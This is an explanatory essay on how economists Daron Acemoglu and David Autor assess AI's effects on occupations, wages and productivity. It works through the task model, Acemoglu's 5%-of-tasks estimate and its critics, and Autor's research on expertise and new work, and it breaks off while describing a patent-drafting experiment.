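# Daron Acemoglu and David Autor on whether AI will automate occupations

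## What do Acemoglu and Autor claim about AI and jobs?

Daron Acemoglu and David Autor are economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who study how technology changes work and wages. Acemoglu shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics with Simon Johnson and James Robinson, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* (2024). He has spent years measuring how industrial robots affect employment and pay. Autor became known for his research on computers in the workplace and on the "China shock", the loss of American manufacturing jobs after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. The two write papers together and, with Johnson, became co-directors of MIT's Shaping the Future of Work initiative, according to MIT Better World.

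Acemoglu and Autor both doubt that AI will soon replace most workers. Acemoglu estimates that within ten years AI will take over about 5% of the work that people do in the American economy. Autor gives no estimate and worries more about what jobs will pay than about how many there will be.

### The task model

Acemoglu and Autor reason from the same model, which they set out in a 2011 chapter of the *Handbook of Labor Economics* and which Acemoglu developed further with the economist Pascual Restrepo. Its basic unit is the task, a single piece of work, and an occupation is a bundle of tasks. An X-ray technician, for example, reads the doctor's request, asks about old injuries, positions the patient, sets the dose, takes the picture, checks that it is sharp enough to use and files it.

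Economists used to treat technology as a single force that made workers more productive. Acemoglu did so for the first fifteen years of his career, as he admits in Conversations with Tyler's *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite* (2026). The task model distinguishes technologies by how they change the bundle of tasks in a job. Automation transfers a task from workers to machines or software, as when software takes over the sharpness check from the technician. Task complementarity means that workers keep a task and get better at it. For example, if software suggests a dose and an angle, the technician still takes the picture but needs fewer retakes. Technology sometimes also creates work that nobody did before, which Autor calls new work and Acemoglu calls new tasks. When CT scanners arrived in the 1970s, for instance, hospitals needed people to run them.

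Exposure is a looser idea than any of these. A task is exposed if AI could perform it or help with it, whether or not anyone uses AI that way. Filing X-ray images is exposed even in a hospital where the technician still does it by hand. The International Monetary Fund estimates that AI will affect almost 40% of jobs worldwide, a figure MIT Sloan sets beside Acemoglu's much smaller one. The IMF's figure measures exposure, not how many people will lose their jobs.

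What happens to workers' pay when the bundle changes? Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, answer with three effects, and the bookkeeping behind them is simple. In any industry,

total pay = value added × labour share,

where value added is the value of what the industry produces minus what it buys from others, and the labour share is the fraction of it that goes to workers. In the simplest version of the model, the labour share is just the fraction of tasks that people perform.

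Suppose an imaging department has $100 of value added and ten equally weighted tasks. Technicians perform eight of them and machines perform two, so the technicians earn $80. Software then takes over two of the technicians' tasks.

The displacement effect lowers the labour share from 80% to 60%, and if nothing else changes, the technicians' total pay drops to $60. But the department can now produce X-rays more cheaply, so doctors order more of them, and the tasks that people still perform need more hours. This is the productivity effect. Value added must grow by a third, to $133, to bring the technicians' total pay back to $80. The reinstatement effect comes from new tasks in which people have the advantage over machines. If the department adds enough of these to raise the labour share to 70%, value added needs to reach only about $114 to bring total pay back to $80.

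Automation always lowers the labour share, but it can raise or lower demand for workers, depending on how much productivity grows. New tasks always raise both the labour share and demand for workers. On this account, the worst technology for workers is one that is only slightly cheaper than the workers it replaces, because it displaces them fully but adds very little output.

There is decent evidence for the displacement effect, though less for whole countries than for firms and industries. Using industry data, Acemoglu and Restrepo attributed three decades of slower American employment growth to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, together with weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. The economist Tyler Cowen, who hosts Conversations with Tyler, objected in July 2026 that a study of France up to 2019 found no harm to the labour share from automation. He added that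 the American share has only slipped from 62% to 60% if one counts the stock that companies give their employees. Acemoglu replied that studies of firms and sectors consistently find a fall, and that national figures also reflect shifts between different kinds of companies. Autor puts the American decline at about eight percentage points in Yascha Mounk's *David Autor on the Scars That Money Can’t Heal*, an interview from spring 2026. Part of the gap between the two American estimates comes from what one counts as pay.

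Acemoglu argues that if companies automate quickly and create few new tasks, the labour share falls and wages may stagnate or drop. He doesn't think that automation is bad or that it usually lowers wages, and he told Cowen that it has spared people a great deal of back-breaking work.

### Acemoglu's 5%

Acemoglu estimates that AI will be able to perform about 5% of tasks profitably within ten years, which would add around 1% to GDP, according to MIT Sloan's summary of his paper *The simple macroeconomics of AI*. He circulated the paper in 2024 and published it in *Economic Policy* in 2025.

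The 5% figure is a share of work, not of jobs, and it weights tasks by pay, so an hour of a surgeon's work counts for more than an hour of a technician's. It doesn't imply that 8 million people, or 5% of the roughly 160 million workers in the United States, would be laid off. The 5% could be a twentieth of everybody's working day or every task in a handful of occupations, which workers would experience very differently. Either way, Acemoglu expects a limited gain in GDP over the ten years, which MIT Sloan quotes him calling "nontrivial, but modest" and much smaller than the revolutionary changes that some people predict.

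Acemoglu returned to the estimate, without changing it, in a July 2026 essay, "Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right", for the first issue of *The Humanist Review of AI*. Huxiu's Chinese translation, *诺贝尔奖得主：如果我们开发得当，AI 不会威胁我们的工作机会* (2026), followed in October. Acemoglu recalls that two years earlier he expected AI to replace no more than 5% of human work over ten years. He explains that by the end of the 2020s AI would be able to automate simple office and cognitive tasks, about 20% of the work in the American economy, and companies would actually automate about a quarter of that within the decade.

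Acemoglu's forecast also still covers the same period, 2024 to 2034. Huxiu's summary above the essay starts the period in 2026 and changes the share of work to a share of employment, but Acemoglu does neither in the essay itself.

Acemoglu now concedes that models have advanced far faster than he and many others expected, but he says there is a shortage of applications that companies can easily adopt and that transform how they produce things. In his own arithmetic, the faster progress should raise the 20%, while the shortage of applications keeps the quarter low. He doesn't redo the calculation in the essay, so the figure he repeated in 2026 is still his 2024 estimate, made with that year's models in mind.

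Acemoglu expects even very good AI models to have little effect on jobs, largely because occupations are bundles of tasks. In *MIT Technology Review*'s *Three things in AI to watch, according to a Nobel-winning economist* (2026), he gives the example of an X-ray technician, who has many different tasks and switches between them easily. Even if software checked images perfectly, someone would still have to position a frightened patient. To do without the technician, a hospital would need a machine for every task and a system for deciding when to move from one to the next.

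For example, suppose AI has a 90% chance of mastering each of an occupation's ten tasks, and the chances are independent. Its chance of mastering all ten is then only about 35%. The assumption of independence is weak, though, because one general-purpose model may learn many of the tasks at once. In that case, AI could automate the occupation much sooner than if the chances were independent.

The July essay adds an argument about reliability, which Acemoglu bases on his own experience with dictation software. He began using Dragon NaturallySpeaking in 1997 because of a repetitive strain injury in both arms. The program was already about 95% accurate, and a later version is advertised as 99% accurate. The last 1% still matters, he writes, because one wrong word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, so users have to proofread every message. Fully automating an occupation means solving this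 "last mile" in each of its tasks, including those that require judgement or dealing with people. He also expects society to refuse to hand over some work completely, such as air traffic control and psychotherapy, and he thinks automating physical work will require more flexible robots. He points out that forecasters have predicted the end of radiologists before, but hospitals now need more of them.

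All of this depends on AI staying uneven across tasks, as Acemoglu recognizes. In June he told Fortune (2026) that huge productivity gains from automation would require "something close to AGI", or artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can match people across the whole range of mental work. He doubts that it is near. AI agents could make AI less uneven because they are designed to carry out a series of steps by themselves, moving from one task to the next. Acemoglu calls marketing them as replacements for people "a losing proposition", in a remark quoted by MIT Shaping the Future of Work, and wants developers to design them to improve what people can do. But if agents learn to switch between tasks as easily as a technician does, the bundle of tasks in a job will protect very few workers and the 5% estimate will turn out to be much too low.

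Acemoglu does not dismiss the models, however. "I think you have to really have your head in the sand" to call AI a stochastic parrot, a machine that produces plausible words without understanding them, he said in August in Nick Lichtenberg's *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis* (2026). He praised the advances in coding and mathematical proof, but he found little evidence of wide adoption outside coding and noted that employment in customer service had barely changed.

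Acemoglu's forecast can be consistent with Autor's statement in January 2026 that at least half of workers already use AI in their jobs. A technician who asks a chatbot to tidy up an email is using AI, but Acemoglu's forecast depends on slower changes, such as hospitals reorganising their imaging departments around it.

### Autor's claim

Autor gave that estimate in *How Is AI Shaping the Future of Work?*, an interview with Issues in Science and Technology. "My concern is not about us running out of jobs per se," he said there, adding that the country is running out of workers. He fears that AI will devalue expertise. People earn good wages because they know how to do something that most others can't. Once a machine can do it too, they will probably find other work, but it is unlikely to pay as well.

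Autor points out that if AI destroys a million jobs and creates a million, the new ones mostly go to different people, which a net count of jobs hides. Lawyers don't retrain as computer scientists in mid-career, though their children may choose different careers. For Autor, the speed of the change therefore matters as much as its size. He would like to see tools that let nurses and X-ray technicians take on more skilled work. Acemoglu wants much the same, which he calls "pro-worker AI", and argued for it in *The Atlantic* in July, in *Automation Led to Economic Misery. AI Doesn’t Have To* (2026).

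Autor is more willing than Acemoglu to name occupations that are being lost. He says medical transcriptionists have pretty much disappeared already and language translation has changed very quickly. This fits the argument that jobs are bundles of tasks fairly well. A transcriptionist's job was close to a single task, turning a doctor's dictation into text, and included little else to keep a person employed.

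It fits less well with the lesson Acemoglu draws from Dragon, whose history he tells as a warning about slow adoption. In his account, the company went through a bankruptcy and several owners, and for two decades consumers got almost nothing out of a technology that kept improving. But one of those owners, Nuance, had turned from consumers to medical and business customers, and Autor finds that an occupation in medical dictation has nearly disappeared. Neither man connects the two, but together they suggest that a technology can disappoint most of its users for twenty years and still help to eliminate an occupation.

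Autor offers a range of scenarios for how far AI will eventually go, but no percentage. He is very confident that medicine, education and the trades will keep employing many people, and that hands-on physical work will need human labour for decades. He says automation is "over-promised" and usually comes later than its designers expect.

Autor also takes seriously the possibility of a world in which labour has no value, though he considers it "a long way away and unlikely". He told Mounk about the economist Wassily Leontief, who compared workers to horses, which are as strong as ever but have largely been replaced by much cheaper engines. Machines may likewise do some work so cheaply that no human wage can compete. But Autor notes that people, unlike horses, can learn many trades, own capital and vote. He thinks even a further fall of 20 percentage points in the labour share would be "pretty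 seismic".

If human work did become obsolete, Autor doubts that everyone would share in the proceeds. His good scenario is the film *WALL-E*, in which robots do all the work and people are rich but purposeless. He thinks *Mad Max* is more likely, with a few people controlling the resources and the rest fighting over them. As a hedge, he suggests giving every child some capital at birth, so that people own part of whatever replaces their labour. That capital would take a long time to grow. The closest he comes to giving a date is telling Issues in Science and Technology, "I do think we have a 20-year lead time."

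## How did Acemoglu arrive at about 5% of tasks, and does the estimate hold?

Acemoglu reached 5% by multiplying two figures based on other researchers' work. He took 20% of work to be exposed to AI, and using AI to be profitable for a quarter of that work (23% before rounding). To estimate economic growth, he then multiplied the 5% by the money AI saves on each task. The arithmetic is right, but the 23% comes from a study of image recognition, and the result is very sensitive to it.

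### Hulten's theorem

Economists often measure an economy's efficiency by its total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. Under Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978, a small productivity gain in one activity raises TFP by that gain times the activity's share of GDP.

If X-rays make up 1% of GDP and hospitals find a way to produce them 10% more cheaply, the hospitals save 0.1% of GDP. The people and equipment they no longer need can produce something else, so TFP rises by 0.1%.

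In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu applies the theorem to tasks:

TFP gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks.

In the formula, only the drop in a task's cost matters, whether AI takes over the task or helps a worker do it faster.

### From 20% to 0.66%

Acemoglu took his exposure scores from *GPTs are GPTs* (2023) by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who used GPT-4 to help judge how much of each task AI could perform. He counted a task as exposed only if that share was more than half, then weighted occupations by their share of total wages, which gave an overall exposure of 19.9%. That figure, and therefore the final 5%, includes tasks that AI could only help with, so the share of work that AI takes over completely would be smaller.

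Using AI for a task also has to save a company money. Maja Svanberg and colleagues (2024) estimated how often computer vision, software that recognises what is in an image, would do so. One of their examples is a small bakery whose five bakers spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients by eye. Automating the checks would save about $14,000 a year in wages, far less than the cost of building and running the system. Svanberg and colleagues found that automation would save money on only 23% of the work that computer vision could do, and Acemoglu applies this figure to every exposed task.

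Acemoglu put the saving on each task at 27%, the average of the results from two early studies of generative AI. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang (2023) gave professionals short writing tasks and let a randomly chosen group use ChatGPT. That group took 40% less time. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (2023) followed about 5,000 customer-support agents while their company gradually introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. Agents with the assistant resolved 14% more problems per hour.

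Labour accounts for only part of what a task costs, about 53.5% on average, and the rest pays for things like computers and buildings. So a 27% saving on labour lowers the total cost by 14.4%. The whole calculation is:

share of tasks affected = 19.9% × 23% = 4.6%

cost saving on those tasks = 27% × 53.5% = 14.4%

TFP gain over ten years = 4.6% × 14.4% = 0.66%

The estimated productivity gain is about 0.064% a year. An April 2024 draft of *The simple macroeconomics of AI* gave a ten-year gain of 0.71%, apparently because Acemoglu then put labour's share of the cost at 57%.

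He also tried more optimistic assumptions. In an experiment by Sida Peng and colleagues (2023), programmers with an AI assistant finished a coding task in 56% less time. Adding this result to the average raises the labour saving to about 37% and the TFP gain to about 0.9%. Allowing for cheaper computer chips has a similar effect.

GDP should grow somewhat more than TFP, because companies invest more when production becomes more efficient. If the capital stock grows in proportion to TFP, Acemoglu gets a GDP gain of 0.93% to 1.16% over the ten years. If companies invest as heavily as they did in earlier automation technologies, the gain could reach 1.56%. He warns that the extra investment doesn't make people better off, since they have to consume less to pay for it.

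Acemoglu doesn't expect much of the gain to reach workers as higher pay. He predicts that AI will increase inequality less than earlier automation did, because the tasks exposed to it are spread more evenly across the population. But he also predicts that it will widen the gap between income from capital and income from work. He singles out women with little education as the group whose real earnings would probably fall.

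### Changing the inputs

The table recalculates the estimate with Acemoglu's labour share but a different share of tasks, a different labour saving, or both. The 64% saving is projected from an experiment described below, assuming several more years of progress.

| Assumption | Share of tasks | Labour saving | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs | 4.6% | 27% | 0.66% |
| AI saves more on each task | 4.6% | 64% | 1.6% |
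| Every exposed task is profitable | 19.9% | 27% | 2.9% |
| Both | 19.9% | 64% | 6.8% |

The share of tasks matters more than the saving on labour costs because it has more room to grow. A company can't save more than 100% of what it spends on labour, so if AI affects only 4.6% of tasks, TFP can't rise by more than about 2.4%. The share of tasks could more than quadruple before it reached the 20% that counted as exposed in 2023, and it could grow further if newer models can do tasks that the 2023 scores excluded. If AI were profitable in half of all work, Acemoglu's estimate of a 27% saving on labour costs would give a TFP gain of 7.2%.

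Even 6.8% is well below some forecasts. Goldman Sachs predicted in 2023 that AI would add 1.5 percentage points a year to American productivity growth, though it was forecasting output per worker, which usually grows faster than TFP. The forecasts surveyed in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) vary widely because they use different methods and time horizons.

The 23% is based on computer vision, which is an odd stand-in for AI in general because a company often has to build a vision system for its own purpose. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026), which estimates these costs for more than 420 tasks, gives the example of software that helps zoologists classify animals. The software does only one job, but it may have to distinguish 500 species, and someone has to supply the examples to train it. A language model that drafts letters can also summarise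 contracts without new training, and millions of customers share the cost of developing it. The bakery's problem mostly disappears when a company can rent a ready-made model for a few dollars.

Acemoglu's defence is that the same economic forces apply to other kinds of AI, and that the exposure scores cover computer vision as well as software built on language models. This reasonably supports the 20% figure, but it doesn't show that automating letter-writing costs as much as automating visual inspection.

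Still, the model's price is only one cost. A company may also have to retrain its staff, check the model's work and reorganise jobs around it. Walsh reports in *A new look at the economics of AI* that Acemoglu also points out that large companies do most of the investing in AI, while small and medium-sized ones do many of the tasks it could help with. The right figure for language models is probably higher than 23%, but it could be well below 100%. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) makes the related complaint that researchers producing such estimates rarely measure how the gains vary across tasks and companies.

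Another problem is that the exposure scores and both productivity studies date from 2023, and Acemoglu used them to forecast a decade. He replies that the scores already allow for anticipated improvements in AI. But someone scoring tasks in 2023 could foresee only some of the improvements to come, and Acemoglu has since conceded that models improved faster than he expected.

### A recalculation that gives 20%

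Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, put newer evidence into the same formula and got a gain of about 20%, thirty times Acemoglu's.

The evidence comes from an experiment with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Merali randomly assigned each of them one of 13 language models or no AI, and paid them $15 for each acceptable piece of work, plus another $15 if expert graders rated it highly. Excluding bonuses, people with AI earned 81% more per minute, mostly because they worked faster. Each year of model progress cut the time per task by a further 8%. Merali projected this trend five years ahead, to the middle of the decade, and estimated a productivity boost of 175%.

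The calculation is then 19.9% × 175% × 57% = 19.9%. The 57% is the labour share from Acemoglu's earlier draft. Merali drops the 23%, assuming automation is profitable because running a model costs little compared with a professional's wages.

Merali uses the 175% productivity gain where Acemoglu uses a cost saving, but a cost saving cannot exceed 100%. A worker who is 175% more productive does 2.75 times as much in an hour, so each task takes about 36% as long, a labour saving of about 64%. With this correction the gain is 7.2%, or 6.8% with Acemoglu's published labour share, as in the last row of the table.

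The mistake is easy to make because the two measures are almost the same for small changes. A worker who is 1% more productive needs about 1% less time. Hulten's theorem is also exact only for very small changes. Suppose an imaging department spends $20 of every $100 on reading images, and software makes the reading ten times as productive, a 900% gain. The department saves $18 and can produce the same X-rays for $82, so its productivity rises by about 22%, not the 180% that comes from multiplying 900% by 20%. Further improvements in reading hardly matter, because the department now spends $80 of that $82 on other tasks.

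The formula can also give too low an answer. If cheaper image reading leads hospitals to use scans in place of more expensive tests, the economy gains more than the original cost saving. This effect could justify the 20% figure only if companies greatly expanded their use of whatever AI made cheaper. In a standard economic model, they would have to use about 2% more of it for every 1% fall in its relative price. Merali doesn't argue that companies would respond this strongly, and assumes that the economy's task structure stays fixed.

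Even after the correction, Merali's inputs imply a gain about ten times Acemoglu's. Dropping the 23% accounts for more of that difference than the faster work does. Keeping the 23% and using only the speed-up Merali measured, without projecting it forward, gives a TFP gain of about 1.1%.

The experiment's results may not carry over to whole jobs. The tasks took about 26 minutes on average, and the gains were much smaller when people had to use several tools in sequence, such as making a chart and emailing it. In those tasks the effect on earnings was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. But participants had only a chatbot with limited access to tools, as Merali acknowledges, so the experiment probably understates what current AI agents can do.

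Merali also found that on analytical tasks, people using AI scored about 4.3 out of 7 on average whichever model they had, while the best models scored above 6 working alone. People improved the work of weak models but made the work of strong ones worse. If this holds outside the experiment, companies could get better results by handing some tasks to AI completely. That would weaken the hope that AI will mainly assist people, and it would mean more automation than a study of AI assistants suggests.

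### What Acemoglu leaves out

The formula covers tasks that AI takes over from people and tasks it helps them with. Acemoglu leaves out three other ways AI could raise productivity, and gives a reason for each.

Acemoglu agrees that new tasks could raise productivity considerably, but he worries that some will be harmful, such as making deepfakes or addictive social media. To gauge the harm, he uses a study by Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues (2023), who found that many users of Instagram and TikTok would prefer a world in which nobody used them. He roughly estimates that social media brings in $53 per user each month and leaves people worse off by the equivalent of $19, or 36 cents for every dollar of revenue. At that rate, if AI added 2% to GDP through activities like these, welfare would fall by 0.72%.

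Acemoglu is right to warn against treating GDP as a measure of welfare, but that's a poor reason to leave new tasks out of a productivity forecast. He has no evidence that harmful new tasks will outnumber useful ones, and he calls the calculation very speculative.

AI could also improve tasks that machines already do, such as by making fraud detection more accurate. In the task model, this raises output without displacing anyone. Acemoglu leaves this effect out because generative AI affects different tasks from the ones robots and earlier software automated, and the exposure scores support this. However, he also says his numbers apply to all AI, and the technology behind chatbots can also help control robots and cars, so his argument is much stronger for ChatGPT than for AI as a whole.

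The remaining omission is faster science. Acemoglu mentions protein folding and new crystal structures, but thinks such large-scale advances are unlikely within ten years. He offers little support for this assumption, though his estimates depend heavily on it. Walsh reports that Acemoglu thinks only two changes would considerably alter his estimates: AI affecting a larger share of tasks, and AI getting better at discovering things like new drugs and materials.

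"Weak links", the steps in research or production that are hard to speed up, are a better argument for caution than the one Acemoglu gives. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises the economist Charles Jones's work on them. If AI proposes a thousand drugs in a week, each one still has to go through years of trials in patients. Weak links can slow the gains from faster research, but they don't justify setting those gains at zero.

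These omissions matter much more for Acemoglu's growth forecast than for his 5% estimate. A new drug, for example, can raise GDP without automating anyone's work. The exception is research on AI itself, because better models could perform more tasks.

### Hard-to-learn tasks and medical diagnosis

Acemoglu thinks even 0.66% may be too high, because the early studies tested AI on easy-to-learn tasks. These tasks, such as boiling an egg, have a clear measure of success and a simple way to achieve it. In a hard-to-learn task, such as finding the cause of a persistent cough, the right decision depends on the circumstances and there is no objective result to learn from. Acemoglu expects AI to help less with these tasks because it has to learn them mostly by copying what people do.

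Acemoglu estimates that at most 73% of exposed tasks are easy for AI to learn, and assumes that AI saves a quarter as much on the others. This multiplies the original estimate by 0.73 + (0.27 × 0.25), or about 0.8, which lowers the TFP gain to 0.53% and the GDP gain to about 0.9%. He calls the assumptions behind these figures speculative.

AI has since become very good at diagnosis, at least in simulations. In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presented a diagnostic system called MAI-DxO, along with a study in *Science*. The system runs several AI agents as a panel of doctors, who question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. The Korean journalist 박 (2026) reports in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* that on 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time. General physicians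 were right 36% of the time when they could use textbooks and the internet, and 22% when they couldn't. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

These results count against the idea that AI will struggle with a task like diagnosis because it has to learn from people. The emergency cases are better evidence than the hardest cases, which hospitals normally give to specialists or teams rather than to general physicians working alone. The study didn't include specialists or teams. According to the Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026), in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, much of the system's improvement came from stronger underlying models. The scores may therefore rise further without much new work on the system itself.

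But somebody already knows the answer to a simulated case, which removes part of what makes diagnosis hard to learn. In a clinic, many coughs go away before anyone finds the cause, so the doctor never learns whether the first guess was right. The doctor must also notice what the patient leaves out, and decide whether a test is worth the risk or whether to wait. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation didn't establish whether patients would do better. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, which could begin to answer that.

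If AI saved as much on hard-to-learn tasks as on easy ones, Acemoglu's estimate would only rise from 0.53% back to 0.66%. Success at diagnosis would matter far more if it meant that AI could profitably do many of the tasks he left out of his 5%.

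## Why does Autor put expertise and new work at the centre?

Acemoglu's formula treats a dollar's worth of exposed work the same no matter who does it. Autor thinks it matters a great deal which tasks AI takes over, because that determines whether the people still doing the job are scarce or easy to replace. By expertise he means the knowledge or competence needed to achieve a particular goal. To show how much scarce expertise is worth, he compares air traffic controllers with crossing guards, who both make quick decisions to prevent fatal collisions. In 2022 the median controller earned $132,250 and the median crossing guard $33,380. Most controllers could start work as crossing guards immediately, but a crossing guard would need years of training to direct aircraft.

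### The hope of 2024

In *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs*, Autor (2024) compares AI with earlier computers and argues that it could undo some of the damage they did. Computers follow explicit rules cheaply and almost without error, so they replaced many of the clerks and production workers who used to do that for a decent wage. Professionals gained because they could get information cheaply and still made the decisions themselves. AI learns from examples, so it can also help with judgement. Autor hopes it will let people with less training do some of the work of doctors, lawyers, programmers and professors, which would give more people good jobs and make these services cheaper.

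Autor's main example is the nurse practitioner, an occupation whose growth had nothing to do with AI. Nurse practitioners are registered nurses with an additional master's degree who diagnose patients and prescribe drugs, which only doctors used to do. Their number in the United States nearly tripled between 2011 and 2022, to about 224,000, and their median salary reached $125,900. Autor gives most of the credit to institutions, though electronic medical records helped later. In the early 1960s, a group of nurses and doctors expected a shortage of family doctors and created the occupation to relieve it. They then had to set up training and certification, and to fight the American Medical Association over what the law would let nurses do.

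So high-stakes work can move to people with less training and still pay well, but technology played only a supporting role. A job that requires a master's degree is also an odd model for helping the 60% of American adults who don't have a bachelor's.

Autor relies partly on the same early studies as Acemoglu for evidence about AI itself. In Noy and Zhang's experiment, the weakest writers with ChatGPT did about as well as the median writer without it. In the customer-support study, new agents with the AI assistant took three months to reach the level that others reached in ten.

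In an experiment by Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues (2023), showing radiologists an AI's predictions didn't improve their diagnoses, even though the predictions were at least as accurate as those of nearly two-thirds of the radiologists. The radiologists often overrode the AI's confident predictions and followed its uncertain ones. Autor concludes that radiologists need training to use AI. A hospital manager might conclude instead that the AI should read some of the images alone, and Microsoft's results on simulated patients have since made that conclusion more tempting.

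Autor uses the example of a YouTube video on replacing a fuse box to explain why the nurse would still be needed. The video is useful to someone who already knows how to handle high-voltage wiring, but dangerous to an amateur, whose fuse box won't look quite like the one in the video. This is a good argument for manual work, but a weaker one for work that consists of text, because AI can often deal with the surprises there too. Autor calls his thesis "not a forecast but a claim about what is attainable".

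### Losing the easy tasks or the hard ones

In *Expertise* (2025), Autor and Neil Thompson, an MIT researcher who studies the economics of computing, turn the argument into a testable model. They add two assumptions to the task model: workers can do any task at or below their own level of expertise but none above it, and everyone in an occupation has to do all of its tasks that machines don't.

If software takes over an occupation's simpler tasks, workers spend more time on the difficult ones. People who were good only at the simple tasks no longer qualify, so the occupation shrinks and pay rises. If software takes over the difficult tasks, almost anybody can do what remains, so more people enter and pay falls. These predictions are about employment and pay relative to other occupations.

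Autor and Thompson illustrate this with accounting clerks and inventory clerks, who both lost much of their routine work to computers. Accounting clerks no longer had to record transactions and reconcile bank statements by hand, so more of their work was problem-solving that required training. Inventory clerks lost tasks like computing prices and compiling inventories, which left them counting, stocking and weighing. The table shows what happened next, with pay adjusted for inflation.

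| | Accounting clerks | Inventory clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Workers in 1980 | 1.62 million | 0.54 million |
| Workers in 2018 | 1.11 million | 1.48 million |
| Hourly pay in 1980 | $13.07 | $14.30 |
| Hourly pay in 2018 | $18.17 | $12.43 |

Accounting clerks' average pay rose by 39%, but few clerks can have received a 39% raise for doing the same job. Some of the increase probably came from lower-paid clerks leaving. If hours per worker stayed the same, accounting clerks as a group earned about 5% less in 2018 than in 1980, because there were far fewer of them.

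To see whether the pattern holds more widely, Autor and Thompson measured expertise using the words in official task descriptions, so that the measure didn't depend on their own opinion of each job. A word indicates expertise if it is rare and nearly always appears in the same subject. "Radiograph" would score highly, for example, but "carry" would not. To find out which tasks each occupation had lost and gained, they then compared the descriptions from 1977 with those from 2018, using software that recognises when two differently worded sentences describe the same task.

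Across 303 occupations, pay fell relative to other jobs where expert tasks disappeared or simple ones were added, and rose in the opposite cases. Employment moved in the opposite direction from pay. The number of tasks had a separate effect on employment, which grew in occupations that gained tasks and shrank in those that lost them. These results help explain why computers reduced employment in routine office and factory jobs without consistently reducing pay. Losing routine tasks lowered relative pay where they were the hard part of the job and raised it where they were the easy part.

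Autor and Thompson acknowledge another explanation for the fall in accounting clerks' employment. A company needs only so much bookkeeping, so it may employ fewer clerks once each one can do more. The model excludes this by assuming that when an occupation's output gets cheaper, customers buy so much more that they spend more on it in total. That's a strong assumption for bookkeeping. The explanation for falling employment depends on it more heavily than the pay results do.

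The model also gives reason to temper the hope of 2024. If AI does the expert part of a doctor's job, more people can do the rest, and the model predicts lower pay for everyone in the occupation. A former nurse who moves into it can still get a big raise, while doctors earn less. But it stays a good job only if the remaining work is hard enough to keep most people out. For nurse practitioners, degree and licence requirements limit entry. London's taxi drivers spent years memorising the city's streets, and navigation apps then made that knowledge nearly worthless. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) accept that the same technology can make some occupations harder to enter and others easier.

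### Where new work came from

After two centuries of automation, there is still work for people to do. Autor attributes this to new work, which produces the reinstatement effect. In *New Frontiers* (2024), Autor, Caroline Chin, Anna Salomons and Bryan Seegmiller tracked new work using the job titles that the US Census Bureau collects and updates. They estimated that about 60% of Americans employed in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940.

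They also compared the text of patents with descriptions of occupations. They took an invention's similarity to workers' tasks as a sign of automation, and its similarity to what an occupation produced as a sign that it would make the occupation's services more useful, as radar did for air traffic controllers. New job titles appeared more often in occupations with many inventions of the second kind, and automation slowed their appearance.

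Two of the findings are less comforting. Until 1980, new work appeared mostly in middle-paid factory and office jobs, but since then it has appeared mostly in highly paid professions and, to a lesser extent, in low-paid services. Automation has also reduced demand for workers more since 1980 than it did before, while the boost to demand from inventions that help workers hasn't grown as much. Autor wrote in the 2024 essay that no economic law makes these two effects balance.

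The same four economists returned to the subject in 2026 with *What makes new work different from more work?*. According to the MIT Stone Center's summary of the same name, 18% of American workers between 2011 and 2023 held jobs introduced since 1970. New work also pays better than additional jobs in existing occupations, which the economists attribute to expertise that few people have yet. This makes sense for the first people who could run a CT scanner, but a new field may also attract people who would have earned well anywhere, so scarcity may not explain the whole premium.

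That 18% averages a bit less than half a percentage point a year over the decades since 1970. Acemoglu's 5% of tasks in ten years is half a point a year. The comparison is rough, because the two figures measure different things and the 18% leaves out new tasks inside old jobs. Still, it suggests that new work at its usual pace could roughly keep up with the pace Acemoglu expects from AI, but would fall far behind if AI automated a third of all work in the same ten years.

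A more basic limitation of the historical record is that people did the new tasks because no machine could. CT scanners, for example, created work for technicians partly because the machines couldn't position patients. The economist Anton Korinek argues that AI could perform new tasks too, and an AI model may be able to learn a new office task as soon as somebody can describe it. This wouldn't show up in the census, because a task that machines do from the start never gets a job title. The history is therefore good evidence that people keep wanting new things, but much weaker evidence that making them will always take human labour.

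### The patent-drafting experiment

New work and expert work both require people to acquire expertise. Most studies of AI at work don't measure this because they look only at what people produce with AI, not at what they can do afterwards without it. In *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*, Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026) measured both among patent lawyers. Patent drafting suits the purpose because it takes years to learn and small mistakes are expensive. For example, a careless "must" or "essential" can needlessly narrow an inventor's rights.

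The experiment began with 133 lawyers at 11 American firms. Ninety, chosen at random, got an AI writing assistant that Google had not yet released, and the other 43 worked without generative AI. After ten days, and again after ninety, all the lawyers drafted part of a patent from notes on an invention, with the first group using the assistant. At ninety days, they all also corrected a flawed patent draft without AI. Patent attorneys from another firm graded all the work without knowing who had used the assistant.

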